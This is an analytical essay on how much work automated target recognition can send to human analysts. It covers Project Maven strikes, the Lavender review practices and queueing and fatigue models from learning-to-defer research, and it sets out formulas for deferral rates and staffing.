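The observers themselves complained that nobody acted on what they saw. None of this is evidence that they had too much to watch. Some of them may well have missed things, since attention usually declines over long hours of watching a mostly quiet fence, but that is an inference from laboratory work.

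### Project Maven since 2017

Maven is the only one of the four cases in which software helped search the imagery. It also has the least public evidence, because the military has released no record of how many detections analysts received, how many were wrong or how long analysts spent checking them.

The first algorithms reached the field in December 2017. Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan, who ran the project, told Defense One that month that a new location always differed a little from the training video. It might have more scrub, fewer buildings, or animals that weren't in the video. His team therefore used the first five days of a deployment to refine the algorithm. During those days, analysts saw frequent errors from a tool that was new to them, and early false alarms tend to teach people to ignore alerts.

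Accuracy was still a problem years later. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps could correctly identify a tank 84 percent of the time, while Maven was right about 60 percent of the time, and around 30 percent in snow. An analyst who checked every detection would often have had to correct the software. But the figures don't include false-alarm rates or a description of the test, so they don't show how much work the corrections would take.

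#### A correct detection and a disputed strike

In one strike, a recognizer worked as intended and still contributed to a terrible result. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), published by the monitoring group Airwars, draws on a book about Maven by the journalist Katrina Manson to describe what happened about 300 meters away.

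Most of the surveillance cameras were trained on the compound. Maven's software detected a vehicle nearby that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, who told the US broadcaster NPR that they were farm laborers on their way home from an olive press. The military rejected his claim. The Pentagon opened a second review after NPR investigated the attack, but never released the results.

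The software correctly detected a vehicle while human attention was elsewhere. The dispute is about who was inside and whether they were a threat. An analyst could have correctly confirmed the label "vehicle" without answering either question. It is impossible to tell whether there was time for a longer review without knowing how many minutes passed between the detection and the attack.

#### Somalia

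Maven arrived in Somalia in the same month as in Iraq and Syria, at an airbase used by US special forces. Its developers had trained models on thousands of hours of drone video from Somalia. Colin Carroll, who oversaw integration of the software, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known wars.

Shabibi compared harm to civilians before and after Maven came into use. He found no evidence for the claim that the software had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The Intercept published the same analysis on November 18, 2026, under the title *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*.

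He also acknowledges that the number of strikes in which Maven played a part is classified. He can therefore only compare two periods, and other things changed between them. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia, which alone could have led to more strikes and more deaths. The analysis is a fair challenge to officials who say the software protects civilians, since they have published no figures to support that claim. It is much weaker evidence that the software caused deaths, and it doesn't measure analysts' workload.

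A military inquiry from the same period is more informative about how people shared doubts. It followed a US strike that killed civilians near El Buur, in central Somalia, in April 2018. The resulting guidance, released as The Intercept's *Attachment 3-2* (2018), requires staff to report any discrepancy to the task force's leaders, however far a strike has advanced, and empowers everyone in the operations center to speak up. The screeners in Uruzgan had voiced their doubts eight years earlier, but only to a crew that didn't have to pass them on. The list of strikes that involved Maven is still secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the software played any part in the El Buur strike.

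#### More targets and less time

The number of targets has grown since then. On February 2, 2024, US aircraft struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and a US Central Command official told Bloomberg that Maven's algorithms had helped find targets for the strikes. She said a person checked every step that involved AI. In 2026, according to the CSIS study discussed earlier, the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran.

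A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds across the whole operation, but reviewers working in parallel could spend longer on each. If 20 reviewers worked throughout and each target needed only one of them, they would have had about 29 minutes per target. Five reviewers would have had about seven. Planners also normally prepare many of the fixed targets for the start of a war well in advance, when they have more time to check them. They would have had far less time to check targets that appeared during the day, such as a moving launcher.

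So it is reasonable to suspect that human review in the Iran war was hurried, especially for moving targets, but the public figures can't confirm it. The military would have to release the number of reviewers on duty, how long each case was open and the share of recommendations that reviewers rejected. Software that records every click could supply all three without extra work for the analysts.

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 published interviews with six intelligence officers about Lavender, software that rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds reviewing each recommendation, mainly to check that the target was a man, even though officers understood that about one in ten recommendations was wrong. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said analysts had to verify each target independently.

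Lavender worked from data about people, so reviewing its output was different from checking a vehicle in a picture. Twenty seconds may be enough to see that a supposed truck is a rock, but it is not enough to establish who somebody is. A reviewer who checks only that the target is male will miss almost every case in which the software picked the wrong man. At that speed one officer could approve 180 names an hour, and if one in ten was wrong, about 18 would be mistakes. That would be over-acceptance on a large scale, and more time would help only if the officers also had other evidence to examine.

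## How to set a deferral rate for a given staff

A unit can work out how much its recognizer may defer before anyone switches the software on. The calculation compares the time that analysts can give to reviews with the time that deferred cases will take up:

d ≤ (u × c × e) ÷ (N × s)

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| d | Deferral rate | To be found |
| u | Highest acceptable utilization | 0.7 |
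| c | Analysts assigned to review | 3 |
| e | Share of each hour they spend reviewing | 1 |
| N | Cases the recognizer examines per minute | 10 |
| s | Review time in minutes | 2 |

Every minute, the analysts supply c × e minutes of review time, and the recognizer creates N × d × s minutes of work. That work should fill no more than a share u of the review time. With the example's figures, the highest deferral rate is 2.1 ÷ 20, or 10.5 percent.

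That assumes the analysts never leave the queue. If each gets 15 minutes of relief an hour, e falls to 0.75 and the ceiling to 7.9 percent. If traffic then doubles to 20 cases a minute, the ceiling falls to 3.9 percent, because the analysts can still review only about 47 cases an hour.

The 70 percent limit is only a rule of thumb. For satellite images due the next morning, a u of 0.9 could be reasonable and would raise the ceiling with relief to about 10 percent.

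The same analysts also handle alerts, so a planner has to subtract the time alerts take. With relief, the three analysts have about 94 usable minutes an hour between them. If they handle 20 alerts an hour at two minutes each, 54 minutes remain, enough for 27 deferrals, and the ceiling on the deferral rate drops from 7.9 to about 4.5 percent.

### From a deferral rate to a staff

The same formula gives the number of analysts that a required deferral rate would need:

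c ≥ (d × N × s) ÷ (u × e)

Suppose a recognizer meets its accuracy target only if it defers 15 percent of cases. At ten cases a minute, with two-minute reviews and 15 minutes' relief, the unit needs 5.7 analysts on review, so it has to fill six seats.

Keeping three seats filled around the clock takes 504 hours a week. If each person averages 35 hours a week on duty after leave, illness and training, that requires 15 people. Six seats require 29. Reviewing deferred cases alone would then take nearly as many people as the 30 video analysts RAND listed for an entire drone patrol.

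A planner also has to turn the rate into cutoffs, which the software uses. One way is to run the recognizer on a few thousand recent cases and adjust the cutoffs until 7.9 percent of the cases fall between them. If snow later makes the recognizer unsure of twice as many vehicles, the same cutoffs will defer twice as many cases, so a unit should set them using cases from difficult days as well as clear ones.

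### Why more deferral can mean more mistakes

The ceiling shows how much work analysts can take. Whether they should take that much depends on how many mistakes they and the software make together:

total error = (1 − d) × m + d × h

Here m is the software's error rate on the cases it keeps, and h is the analysts' error rate on the cases it defers. The figures below are invented.

| Deferral rate | Software's error on cases it keeps | Analysts' error on deferred cases | Total error |
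|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 percent | – | 5 percent |
| 10 percent, attentive analysts | 3 percent | 5 percent | 3.2 percent |
| 20 percent, overloaded analysts | 2 percent | 20 percent | 5.6 percent |
| 20 percent, enough analysts | 2 percent | 5 percent | 2.6 percent |

In 1,000 cases, the software alone makes 50 mistakes. When it defers the 200 cases it is least sure of, it makes 16 mistakes on the other 800, so it would have got 34 of the deferred cases wrong. Overloaded analysts get 40 of them wrong, six more than the software would have.

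Deferring the second hundred cases reduces mistakes if the analysts can keep up, because the software would make 11 mistakes on them and attentive analysts would make five. But overloaded analysts also make more mistakes on the first hundred. Deferring 20 percent therefore beats deferring 10 percent only if analysts err on less than 8 percent of all the cases they receive. If ten cases arrive each minute and each review takes two minutes, deferring 20 percent while keeping analysts within the 70 percent limit takes six analysts without relief or eight with it.

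*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) builds the decline into the deferral rule by letting human accuracy vary with the number of cases the person has already handled. It also sets lower and upper limits on that number. But the model's workload count only goes up, so a break does not restore the simulated analyst's accuracy.

Total error also gives a missed launcher and a false alarm equal weight, so when targets are rare, a program that rejects everything can still score well. A planner should calculate misses and false alarms separately, or decide how much worse one is than the other.

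### Which cases to defer

Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025) took the second approach in *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, a study funded by Canada's defence department. Volunteers watched a simulated radar screen, clicked on moving objects and used a decision tree to label each one hostile or not. Anyone who followed the tree correctly would catch 87 percent of hostile objects and mislabel 4.6 percent of the others as hostile. The software used a cruder tree, which would catch 81 percent of hostile objects and mislabel 18 percent of the others.

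The researchers set the penalty for a miss at 12 and for a false alarm at 8. For each object, the software calculates the expected gain from deferring by subtracting the expected penalty of the operator's answer from that of its own best guess. The table shows this gain for an operator with time to follow the tree and for one with 15 objects to label in two minutes. A simple model in the same paper estimates the second operator's rates at about 75 and 20 percent.

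| Software's estimate that the object is hostile | Gain from deferring, operator has time | Gain from deferring, operator has 15 objects |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 0.2 | −1.1 |
| 40 percent | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| 95 percent | −1.1 | −2.6 |

Deferral helps most with the object at 40 percent, where the software's two possible mistakes have the same expected loss. The object at 5 percent is worth deferring only if the operator has time. Deferring the object at 95 percent makes the expected result worse, even with a careful operator, because the tree misses 13 percent of hostile objects.

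For each number of objects it could defer, the software ranks the objects by gain at that workload and adds up that many gains from the top of the list. It then picks the number with the largest sum. Kaza and colleagues proved that this minimizes the expected loss if the estimates and the operator's error rates are right.

They then tested the ranking rule on 14 people with batches of 30 objects, comparing it with a rule that deferred a fixed number of objects chosen at random. The random rule deferred seven objects per batch, and the ranking rule rarely deferred more than nine. Over 12 batches, the random rule deferred 84 objects and the ranking rule between 70 and 100, so the workloads were similar, but the ranking rule produced clearly lower costs. Random choice is a weak comparison, because even a simple recognizer with two cutoffs selects doubtful cases to defer.

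In their computer simulations, deferring the same number of cases from each batch, chosen by rank, worked about as well as letting the number vary. But the best number varied little between those batches, so a fixed number could do noticeably worse where batches differ more.

### Target recognition with a "no declaration" option

Researchers at the Air Force Institute of Technology approached the problem without assigning penalties to errors. Their software may decline to label a target, which they call a non-declaration. *Optimization of Automatic Target Recognition with a Reject Option* (Laine, 2005) gives a method for choosing the cutoffs. Laine's supervisor, Kenneth Bauer, advised several dissertations on the subject.

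*A Hybrid Template-Based Composite Classification System* (Turnbaugh, 2009) describes software that leaves a case unlabeled if its score falls within a band, defined by a center and half-width. A center of 0.55 and a half-width of 0.35 would give the cutoffs of 0.2 and 0.9 used earlier. An optimization program searches for the band, sensors and method of combining them that perform best within limits that a decision maker sets. The limits include maximum rates for critical and lesser errors, a minimum hit rate, and a minimum share of cases that the software must label.

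*A mathematical framework to optimize ATR systems with non-declarations and sensor fusion* (2008) gives the reason for using limits. Mistaking a friendly vehicle for a hostile one may be very harmful, but the harm is hard to quantify. A commander who can't say whether a miss should have a weight of 12 and a false alarm a weight of 8 may still be able to say how many of each are tolerable.

Staffing could determine the minimum share of cases that the software must label. If at most 7.9 percent of cases can be deferred, the software must label at least 92.1 percent. But Turnbaugh's formulation treats this minimum as a preference, and it limits budget, weight, bandwidth and computing time but not the time people would need to settle the unlabeled cases. Laine's framework counts only the time the classification system takes. Laine also found that performance depended on the maximum share of cases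 the software could refuse, so results obtained under a limit chosen without regard to staff could mislead a unit that must use a lower one.

The limits may also leave few usable threshold settings. Albrecht (2005), in *Combat Identification with Sequential Observations, Rejection Option, and Out-of-Library Targets*, compared two classifiers and found that, in some cases, 25 percent of the possible settings met every requirement for one but only 1 percent did for the other. Adding a staffing limit can only reduce the number of acceptable settings. If none are left, the unit has to find more analysts, get better software, examine fewer cases or accept more mistakes.

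Turnbaugh also changed the test for doubt to whether the top two scores are too close, a common problem when a recognizer chooses among many vehicle types. In one of his examples, the best type scores 0.48, the next 0.42 and the worst 0.01. The rule compares the gap between the top two, 0.06, with a set percentage of the range from best to worst, 0.47. At 10 percent, the gap is wide enough and the software names the vehicle. At 20 percent, it declines to name it. An analyst who only needs to know that the object is a tank doesn't need to review a near tie between two kinds of tank.

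Civilian research on deferral has begun to include staffing. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) gives each person or program a long-run limit that can stand for availability, workload or staffing. No published military requirement or test guidance appears to tie a recognizer's deferral rate to staffing. The Air Force had standards for how many people should watch a video feed, and its researchers had limits on how many cases software could refuse, but the standards and the limits were separate.

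### Second looks

Analysts can defer cases too, by putting a difficult image back in the queue. Bertuccelli and Cummings tested this in *Operator Choice Modeling for Collaborative UAV Visual Search Tasks* with 36 people, who each directed six simulated drones and searched aerial pictures for objects such as a fighter jet or a helicopter pad. A new search location appeared about every 30 seconds, and every picture contained a target.

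In one 20-minute session, participants had to answer before moving on. In another, they could set a picture aside, and a message suggested doing so after 25 seconds. In a third, the software took the picture away after 25 seconds.

| | Had to answer | Could set aside | Software set aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that were correct | 73 percent | 80 percent | 78 percent |
| Average search time | 21.8 seconds | 19.8 seconds | 18.9 seconds |
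| All possible targets found | 54–55 percent | 53 percent | 51 percent |

Accuracy improved, but participants found no more targets. The accuracy figure excludes unanswered pictures, and participants mostly used deferral to avoid hard ones. They deferred 524 pictures on the first look and returned to only 311, so about four in ten never got a second look. Participants who looked again more often tended to find a smaller share of the targets.

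People were wrong 22.7 percent of the time on first looks, 41.5 percent when they looked again, and 63.2 percent on third looks. Bertuccelli and Cummings suspected that people were guessing to avoid seeing the same picture again. But the pictures that came back were also the hardest, so the error rate would probably have risen even if people had tried just as hard.

In this experiment, people saw the same picture on the second look. A later satellite pass, a view from another angle or a different analyst would add information and could make a second look much more useful.

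The review time in the ceiling formula has to include the time analysts spend returning to cases they set aside. People in the experiment set aside about 15 percent of pictures on the first look. If analysts set aside the same share of cases after a two-minute review, and later spent another two minutes on each, the average case would take 2.3 minutes and the ceiling with relief would fall from 7.9 to 6.8 percent. A unit that lets analysts set cases aside also needs someone to check that they return to them.

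### Planning for the busy hours

Traffic varies, so a planner has to decide which value of N to use. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) describes a benchmark that allocates review capacity from expected arrival and service rates and assumes that people review accepted cases immediately. This ignores the time cases spend waiting for review, as does the ceiling formula if N is a daily average.

If traffic doubles for an hour while the three analysts with 15 minutes' relief are using the 7.9 percent rate, the recognizer defers about 94 cases. The analysts can clear at most 67 or 68, so about 27 are left over. When traffic returns to normal, the team can clear about 20 extra cases an hour, so it needs another 80 minutes to catch up. By then, leftover cases from live video will usually have expired.

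If the unit plans for the doubled traffic instead, it defers 3.9 percent all day. The analysts can then keep up during the surge. In normal hours, however, they are busy only 35 percent of the time, while the software decides another 24 doubtful cases an hour without them. Planning for the peak therefore leads to more software mistakes in quiet periods, and the unit can estimate how many with the total-error formula.

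A compromise is to plan for a level that traffic rarely exceeds, measured over periods about as long as a case stays useful. If cases stay useful for ten minutes, the planner can count arrivals in every ten-minute period for a month. If 95 percent of those periods average 16 cases a minute or fewer, the ceiling on the deferral rate is 4.9 percent. The other 5 percent of periods add up to more than an hour a day, and in a war they may be the most important ones.

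After the events at Pokhran and Nahal Oz, a planner should look for the hour with the most cases per analyst, which isn't always the hour with the most traffic. Suppose three analysts share 12 cases a minute on a weekday and two share nine a minute on a holiday. The holiday has less traffic, but each analyst gets 4.5 cases a minute instead of four, so the ceiling on the deferral rate is 5.8 percent rather than 6.6 percent.

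### What happens to cases nobody reviews

Even a careful plan will leave some cases unreviewed, so the unit has to decide in advance how to treat them. In the earlier example, 400 of 2,000 cases are deferred. The three analysts review 300 at their normal pace, get 15 wrong, and leave 100 unreviewed. The software makes 32 mistakes on the 1,600 cases it kept. We assume one in five of the unreviewed cases contains a target.

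| Treatment of the 100 unreviewed cases | Mistakes among them | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Software's best guess stands | 17 | 64 |
| Reject all | 20, all missed targets | 67 |
| Label at random | 50 | 97 |
| Accept all | 80, all false alarms | 127 |

When analysts' deferred detections are all rejected, every mistake is a missed target, even though the results look nearly as good as those from using the software's guess. Rejecting them all could be the worst choice for a patrol on a mined road, and forwarding the sightings marked "unreviewed" might be better. An unreviewed detection shouldn't count as an identification for a strike.

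How a system handles unreviewed cases can also distort measurements of analysts' accuracy. Kaza and colleagues gave people two minutes to label 6, 9, 12 or 15 objects as hostile or not, and the computer labeled any leftovers at random. Their results roughly fit a simple model in which people use the tree to label up to ten objects, at 12 seconds each, and the computer randomly labels the rest. With 15 objects, the model predicts a hit rate of 75 percent and a false-alarm rate of 20 percent, compared with 87 and 4.6 percent when people have time to label every object.

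In that model, people's judgment stays constant, and the whole decline comes from five random labels. If the leftover items had kept the software's labels, the hit rate would have been about 85 percent and the false-alarm rate 9 percent. The model fits the results only to within ten percentage points, so people may also have become less accurate. But a unit whose results fall under load should check how many of the "human" answers came from a person.

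Sending excess work to someone else helps only if that person has time for it. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for managing human review of AI output in fields where mistakes have serious consequences, includes a separate path for work above the reviewers' limit. It notes that this path also needs a limit, or a second queue will form.

### Measuring analysts on real shifts

This method depends on the review time, s, and the analysts' error rate, h, and a unit has to measure them together. Analysts under pressure can cut a two-minute review to one minute but make more mistakes. If the unit records only review time, their capacity will appear to double and the unit will miss the extra mistakes.

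Small errors in s can change utilization substantially. At the 7.9 percent rate, utilization rises from 70 to 87.5 percent if reviews take 2.5 minutes instead of two. Bertuccelli and Cummings, in *Scenario-based robust scheduling for collaborative human-UAV visual search tasks*, showed that software for scheduling people's image searches also performs worse when its estimates are wrong. A cautious planner would use a review time from the high end of the measured range.

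Existing trials are mostly too short or too small to supply these numbers. In *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026), four military analysts wrote a target report by hand and immediately afterward rated its mental demand at 6 out of 7 on average. Such ratings help compare ways of writing a report, but they don't show how many reports an analyst can write in a night.

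Kaza's volunteers worked in two-minute rounds and could rest as long as they liked between them, to keep fatigue out of the results. The researchers also excluded anyone who finished less than 55 percent of the objects, which removed 10 of the 28 people in the experiment that measured error rates. These exclusions matter for staffing because a real unit can't discard the analysts who fall behind.

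*Flow-by-Flow* suggests using records of ordinary work instead. For each type of task, the organization plots daily workload against missed defects, wrong approvals and decisions it later had to reverse. It keeps the workload below the point where errors start to rise, and plants known errors from time to time to see whether reviewers still catch them. An exploitation unit could do much of this from its software's logs. But busy days may also be days of bad weather or heavy fighting, when the images are harder to interpret, so the plot alone can't show that workload caused the mistakes.

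A trial can separate the two by changing the deferral rate on purpose. The unit might run at 5 percent on some shifts and 8 percent on others, in random order. The trial would include nights, weekends and the last hours of long shifts, and analysts would keep their usual chat and reporting duties. The unit could measure how often analysts were wrong by mixing in test images with known answers at about the real prevalence.

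Such a trial needs about 430 test images at each deferral rate to distinguish a 5 percent error rate from a 10 percent one with reasonable confidence. If the three analysts receive one test image for every five real cases and stay within the 70 percent limit, together they see about eight test images an hour, so each rate needs about 55 hours, or nearly five 12-hour shifts. The actual time is longer because answers from the same three people aren't independent, and measuring misses alone takes longer still when few of the images contain targets.

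The unit would have to repeat at least part of the trial when the software changes. Suppose half of the deferred cases take one minute to review and half take three, and an update lets the recognizer settle the one-minute cases by itself. The analysts have less work, but the average review now takes three minutes instead of two, so the ceiling on the deferral rate falls from 7.9 to about 5.3 percent. A developer who saw the deferral rate drop to 3.9 percent and assumed it could safely go back up to 7.9 percent would overload the analysts.

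## Deferral rules that respond to the backlog

A unit that sets its cutoffs to defer 7.9 percent of cases on average will seldom defer exactly that share in a given hour. The share of scores that fall between the cutoffs depends on the weather, the terrain and what is in view. Suppose it is 6 percent on a clear morning and 18 percent in the afternoon haze. A recognizer that examines 600 cases an hour will then defer 36 an hour in the morning and 108 in the afternoon, more than the 90 an hour that three analysts can clear. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of tests for software working on unfamiliar data, notes that a desired deferral rate is difficult to maintain when the data change.

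The deferral rate can also stay level when it ought to rise, so a steady rate doesn't show that the recognizer is still accurate. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) describes tests that included cancer images from a hospital outside the training data. The further the data was from the training data, the worse the programs became at picking out hard cases, and the more often they were confidently wrong. A sudden change in the rate is still a useful warning. *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes an alarm that goes off when the share of cases a program accepts at a fixed threshold leaves its expected range.

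The unit could instead fix the deferral rate and always send analysts the most doubtful 8 percent of cases. Haze would then not increase their workload, but they would spend clear mornings on easy cases while the recognizer classified hard ones without review in the afternoon. A better rule has to weigh the risk of a mistake against the demands on analysts' time.

### Chow's rule

The engineer C. K. Chow worked out decades ago that software should defer a case when the expected loss from its own error is greater than the loss from a review. If an error counts as a loss of 1 and a review as a loss of 0.2, the software should defer any case it has more than a 20 percent chance of getting wrong. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains that, for a choice between "target" and "no target", this means answering "target" when the probability of a target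 is above 0.8, answering "no target" when it is below 0.2, and deferring everything between.

By the same reasoning, if the scores are true probabilities, cutoffs of 0.2 and 0.9 make sense only if a miss is five times as bad as a review and a false alarm is ten times as bad as a review. But a crew protecting a convoy would probably consider a miss worse than a false alarm.

Chow's rule is optimal only if the software has the exact probabilities, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible in practice. The basic rule also assigns every review the same cost. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version in which the cost can vary by case, so an image that takes longer to check could have a higher cost. Neither version includes the delay that each deferred case causes for the cases behind it.

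### Adding the cost of waiting

In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, published in October 2026, Vasileios Saketos, William Réveillard and colleagues at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm include that delay. Their software is a language model that answers questions, with at most one question arriving per round. The system either accepts the model's answer or defers the question to a pool of experts. The queue then changes as follows:

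next queue = current queue + 1 if the system defers − cases the experts finish

The queue can't fall below zero, and it has a maximum length, beyond which the system has to accept the model's answer. There are three costs:

- a holding cost for every case in the queue, charged each round
- a review cost for every deferral
- an error cost for every wrong answer the system accepts

Saketos and colleagues prove that the best rule defers a case only if

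error cost × chance that the model is wrong > marginal cost of deferral

The marginal cost is the review cost plus the expected increase in future costs from having one more case in the queue. It rises with the backlog. If the holding cost is zero and the queue never fills, the marginal cost equals the review cost, and the rule is the same as Chow's.

In the main experiments, the penalty is 1 for an error, 0.25 for a review and 0.03 for each round a case waits. The experts finish a case in 35 percent of rounds, and the queue holds at most eight cases. The penalty added by deferring one more case is easiest to calculate in the last round, when no more cases will arrive. A case deferred to an empty queue waits an average of 1.9 further rounds, which adds 0.06 to the 0.25 for review. If seven cases are already waiting, deferring another adds about 22 case-rounds of waiting, for a penalty of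 0.66 on top of the review.

| Cases already waiting | Extra waiting, in rounds | Marginal cost of deferral | Defer if the chance of error is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 | 0.31 | 31 percent |
| 3 | 10.4 | 0.56 | 56 percent |
| 7 | 21.9 | 0.91 | 91 percent |
| 8 | – | Queue full | Never |

The system therefore sends an answer with a 40 percent chance of being wrong to an expert when the queue is empty, but accepts it when three cases are waiting. Earlier in the run, the marginal cost at an empty queue is at least 0.31, because a case deferred then can also delay later ones.

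These numbers would be too strict for a recognizer that only decides between "target" and "no target". If its probabilities are right and both errors carry the same penalty, its best guess is never more than 50 percent likely to be wrong, so it would stop deferring once three cases were waiting. A unit would have to choose penalties that fit its own work. The software would then only have to look up the cutoff for the current queue length.

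### Learning only from reviewed cases

Applying the rule requires an estimate of the software's error rate at each level of confidence. Only deferred cases provide data for this estimate, because nobody checks the answers the software accepts, and the data from each case isn't available until an expert reaches it.

Because of this, software that relies on simple averages can leave an early error uncorrected. If the first few reviewed answers at some confidence level happen to be right, the software rates that level as reliable and stops deferring those cases. It then gets no more reviews at that level, so the estimate is never corrected. In one of the question-answering experiments, 100 runs of such a program each deferred between 15 and 31 percent of questions. Their extra loss, compared with a rule that knew the true accuracies from the start, ranged from 11 to 10,658, where a single wrong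 answer counts as 1, and was generally highest in the runs that deferred least.

Saketos and colleagues avoid this problem by having the software use the lowest accuracy that is still plausible. The figure starts at zero for every level and rises as reviews come in. For a run of 100,000 questions, their formula gives an accuracy of about 15 percent after nine correct answers in ten reviews, and about 68 percent after 90 in 100. A second version is less cautious and needs fewer reviews.

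The researchers tested both versions on school mathematics, competition mathematics and medical exam questions, using three small language models. Each model answered each question 20 times, and the share of answers that agreed served as its confidence. This confidence was a useful guide to accuracy on the mathematics questions but nearly useless on the medical ones, where the largest model was right only 79 percent of the time even when all 20 answers agreed. The table shows the average extra cost over 100,000 medical questions with that model.

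| Rule | Extra cost |
|---|---|
| Assumes the worst and counts the queue (two versions) | 40 and 100 |
| Uses simple averages and counts the queue | 2,237 |
| Trusts the model's confidence and counts the queue | 2,579 |
| Assumes the worst but ignores the queue (two versions) | 5,248 and 7,611 |

Ignoring the queue was the most damaging mistake here, though it mattered much less where experts had time to spare. On school mathematics, the same model was right about 95 percent of the time and the queue was almost always empty. In that setting, the less cautious version had an added penalty of 35 when it counted the queue and 71 when it didn't. Counting the queue made no difference when the experts could clear every case before the next arrived.

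No people took part in these experiments. The experts' answers came from the answer keys, and a random number generator set their speed, so the results show how well the rule handles a queue when the reviewers are ideal.

### Moderators and individual workloads

Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, study the same problem on social media, where software has to keep or remove each post and can send some to human moderators. They cite figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers for Facebook, or four million posts a month for each reviewer. Platforms typically send a post for review if its estimated harm falls between two fixed thresholds, but they show that this can work badly when the numbers of posts and moderators vary.

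Their rule estimates the harm of deciding without a person over the whole time a post will be visible. It sends the post for review if that harm, suitably weighted, exceeds the number of similar posts already waiting. Unlike Saketos and colleagues, they also let the software choose which kind of post moderators see next. They prove that the rule's average loss, compared with a benchmark with the same staff, grows only with the square root of how long posts stay visible. If no posts are reviewed, or if people make every decision, the loss can grow in direct proportion to that time.

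The software sometimes defers a post mainly because the reviewer's answer would improve its later decisions. These posts go to the front of the queue, but only one can be waiting at a time, so they can't crowd out other work. An exploitation unit could likewise reserve a place in its queue for a type of vehicle or terrain where it has few reviewed cases.

Neither paper distinguishes one reviewer from another. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that predicts how likely each expert is to be right about each case. An optimization program then assigns the cases to maximize the team's correct decisions within each expert's workload limit. Suppose one ship and one truck are waiting, and analysts A and B can each take one more case. A is right about 95 percent of ships and 90 percent of trucks,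 while B is right about 90 percent of ships and 70 percent of trucks. Although A is better at ships than at trucks, A should get the truck and B the ship, because the expected number of correct answers is then 1.80 instead of 1.65.

The method needs only one expert's answer for each training case, which suits a unit where two analysts seldom review the same image. But a workload limit does not reflect the queue, since an analyst may be within the limit for the shift and still have six urgent cases waiting.

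### When the software or the analyst gets worse

Haze makes the recognizer less reliable and fills the queue. Wang and Rachev (2026) model both effects in *Operating Imperfect AI*. A longer queue raises the risk threshold above which the software defers a case, while a less reliable machine lowers that threshold. The second result depends on the assumption that the extra errors matter more than the extra crowding, which they consider typical of high-stakes work.

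The paper also reports a simulation in which its rule cost 55 percent less than the best fixed threshold, but the figures are inconsistent. With the fixed threshold, an average of only 0.22 cases were waiting or under review, so the five reviewers received almost no cases. Given the paper's costs and arrival rates, a fixed threshold of 0.3 would cost about 23 a minute, less than the 26 reported for the supposedly optimal rule. Raising the threshold as the backlog grows still makes sense, but this simulation gives no reliable estimate of the benefit.

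Wang and Rachev assume that reviewers are perfect and never tire. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, drop that assumption. They cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared 83 percent of healthy cases in the early morning but only 72 percent in the late morning. Their software tracks whether the expert's recent answers were right and defers less when the expert starts to make mistakes. It did better than a rule that ignored time, although the experts in the tests were simulated.

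Because this method tracks an expert's recent results, it can in principle detect that the expert has recovered after a break, unlike the model in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*. But it needs prompt feedback on whether the expert was right, which in an exploitation unit would usually mean relying on test images.

None of these papers combines a queue with reviewers who tire, although an exploitation unit has both.

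### How well the assumptions fit military work

Saketos and colleagues assume that experts are always right. If they aren't, deferring a case removes only part of the risk. Suppose the recognizer has a 40 percent chance of getting a case wrong. Deferring it to an analyst who errs 5 percent of the time lowers the probability of error by 0.35, which still exceeds the marginal cost of 0.31 at an empty queue. If a tired analyst errs 15 percent of the time, the reduction is only 0.25, and the case should stay with the recognizer even when the queue is empty.

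Analysts' mistakes also corrupt what the software learns. People tend to miss rare targets, so analysts will mark "no target" on some of the launchers that the recognizer had tentatively rejected and sent for review. The recognizer will count those as correct rejections and become more likely to reject similar cases without review.

The cases are assumed to be independent of one another, but sightings in a convoy or a firefight come in clusters. A short queue may therefore be about to fill, in which case the calculated penalty for deferral will be too low. *Optimal Targeting in Dynamic Systems* (2025) allows arrivals to depend on congestion, using the example of a customer support line, which customers may avoid when it is busy. Vehicles on a battlefield won't stay away because the analysts' queue is long. An opponent who knew how the rule worked could fill the queue with decoys so that the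 recognizer would decide more of the real cases alone.

The costs are the hardest inputs to supply, because someone has to express a missed launcher and a minute's delay in the same units. A wrong guess at the holding cost can change the deferral rate substantially. In one of Saketos and colleagues' simulations, raising the holding cost from 0.005 to 0.5 per round cut the share of deferred questions from 50 to 23 percent. Accuracy fell from 91 to 81 percent, with deferred questions counted as correct.

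A constant holding cost also doesn't suit live video, because it treats every minute of waiting alike, even the one in which a sighting expires. Lykouris and Weng's model is closer to live video, because each post matters only for a limited time. A constant cost is more reasonable for satellite images.

### Busy periods

The most serious objection to such a rule is that it leaves more doubtful cases to the machine when a unit is busiest. An exploitation crew is often busiest during a firefight, when a mistake is most likely to kill someone. The recognizer in the worked example would defer a vehicle it had a 40 percent chance of misidentifying if the road was quiet, but would classify it without an analyst once fighting had put three cases in the queue.

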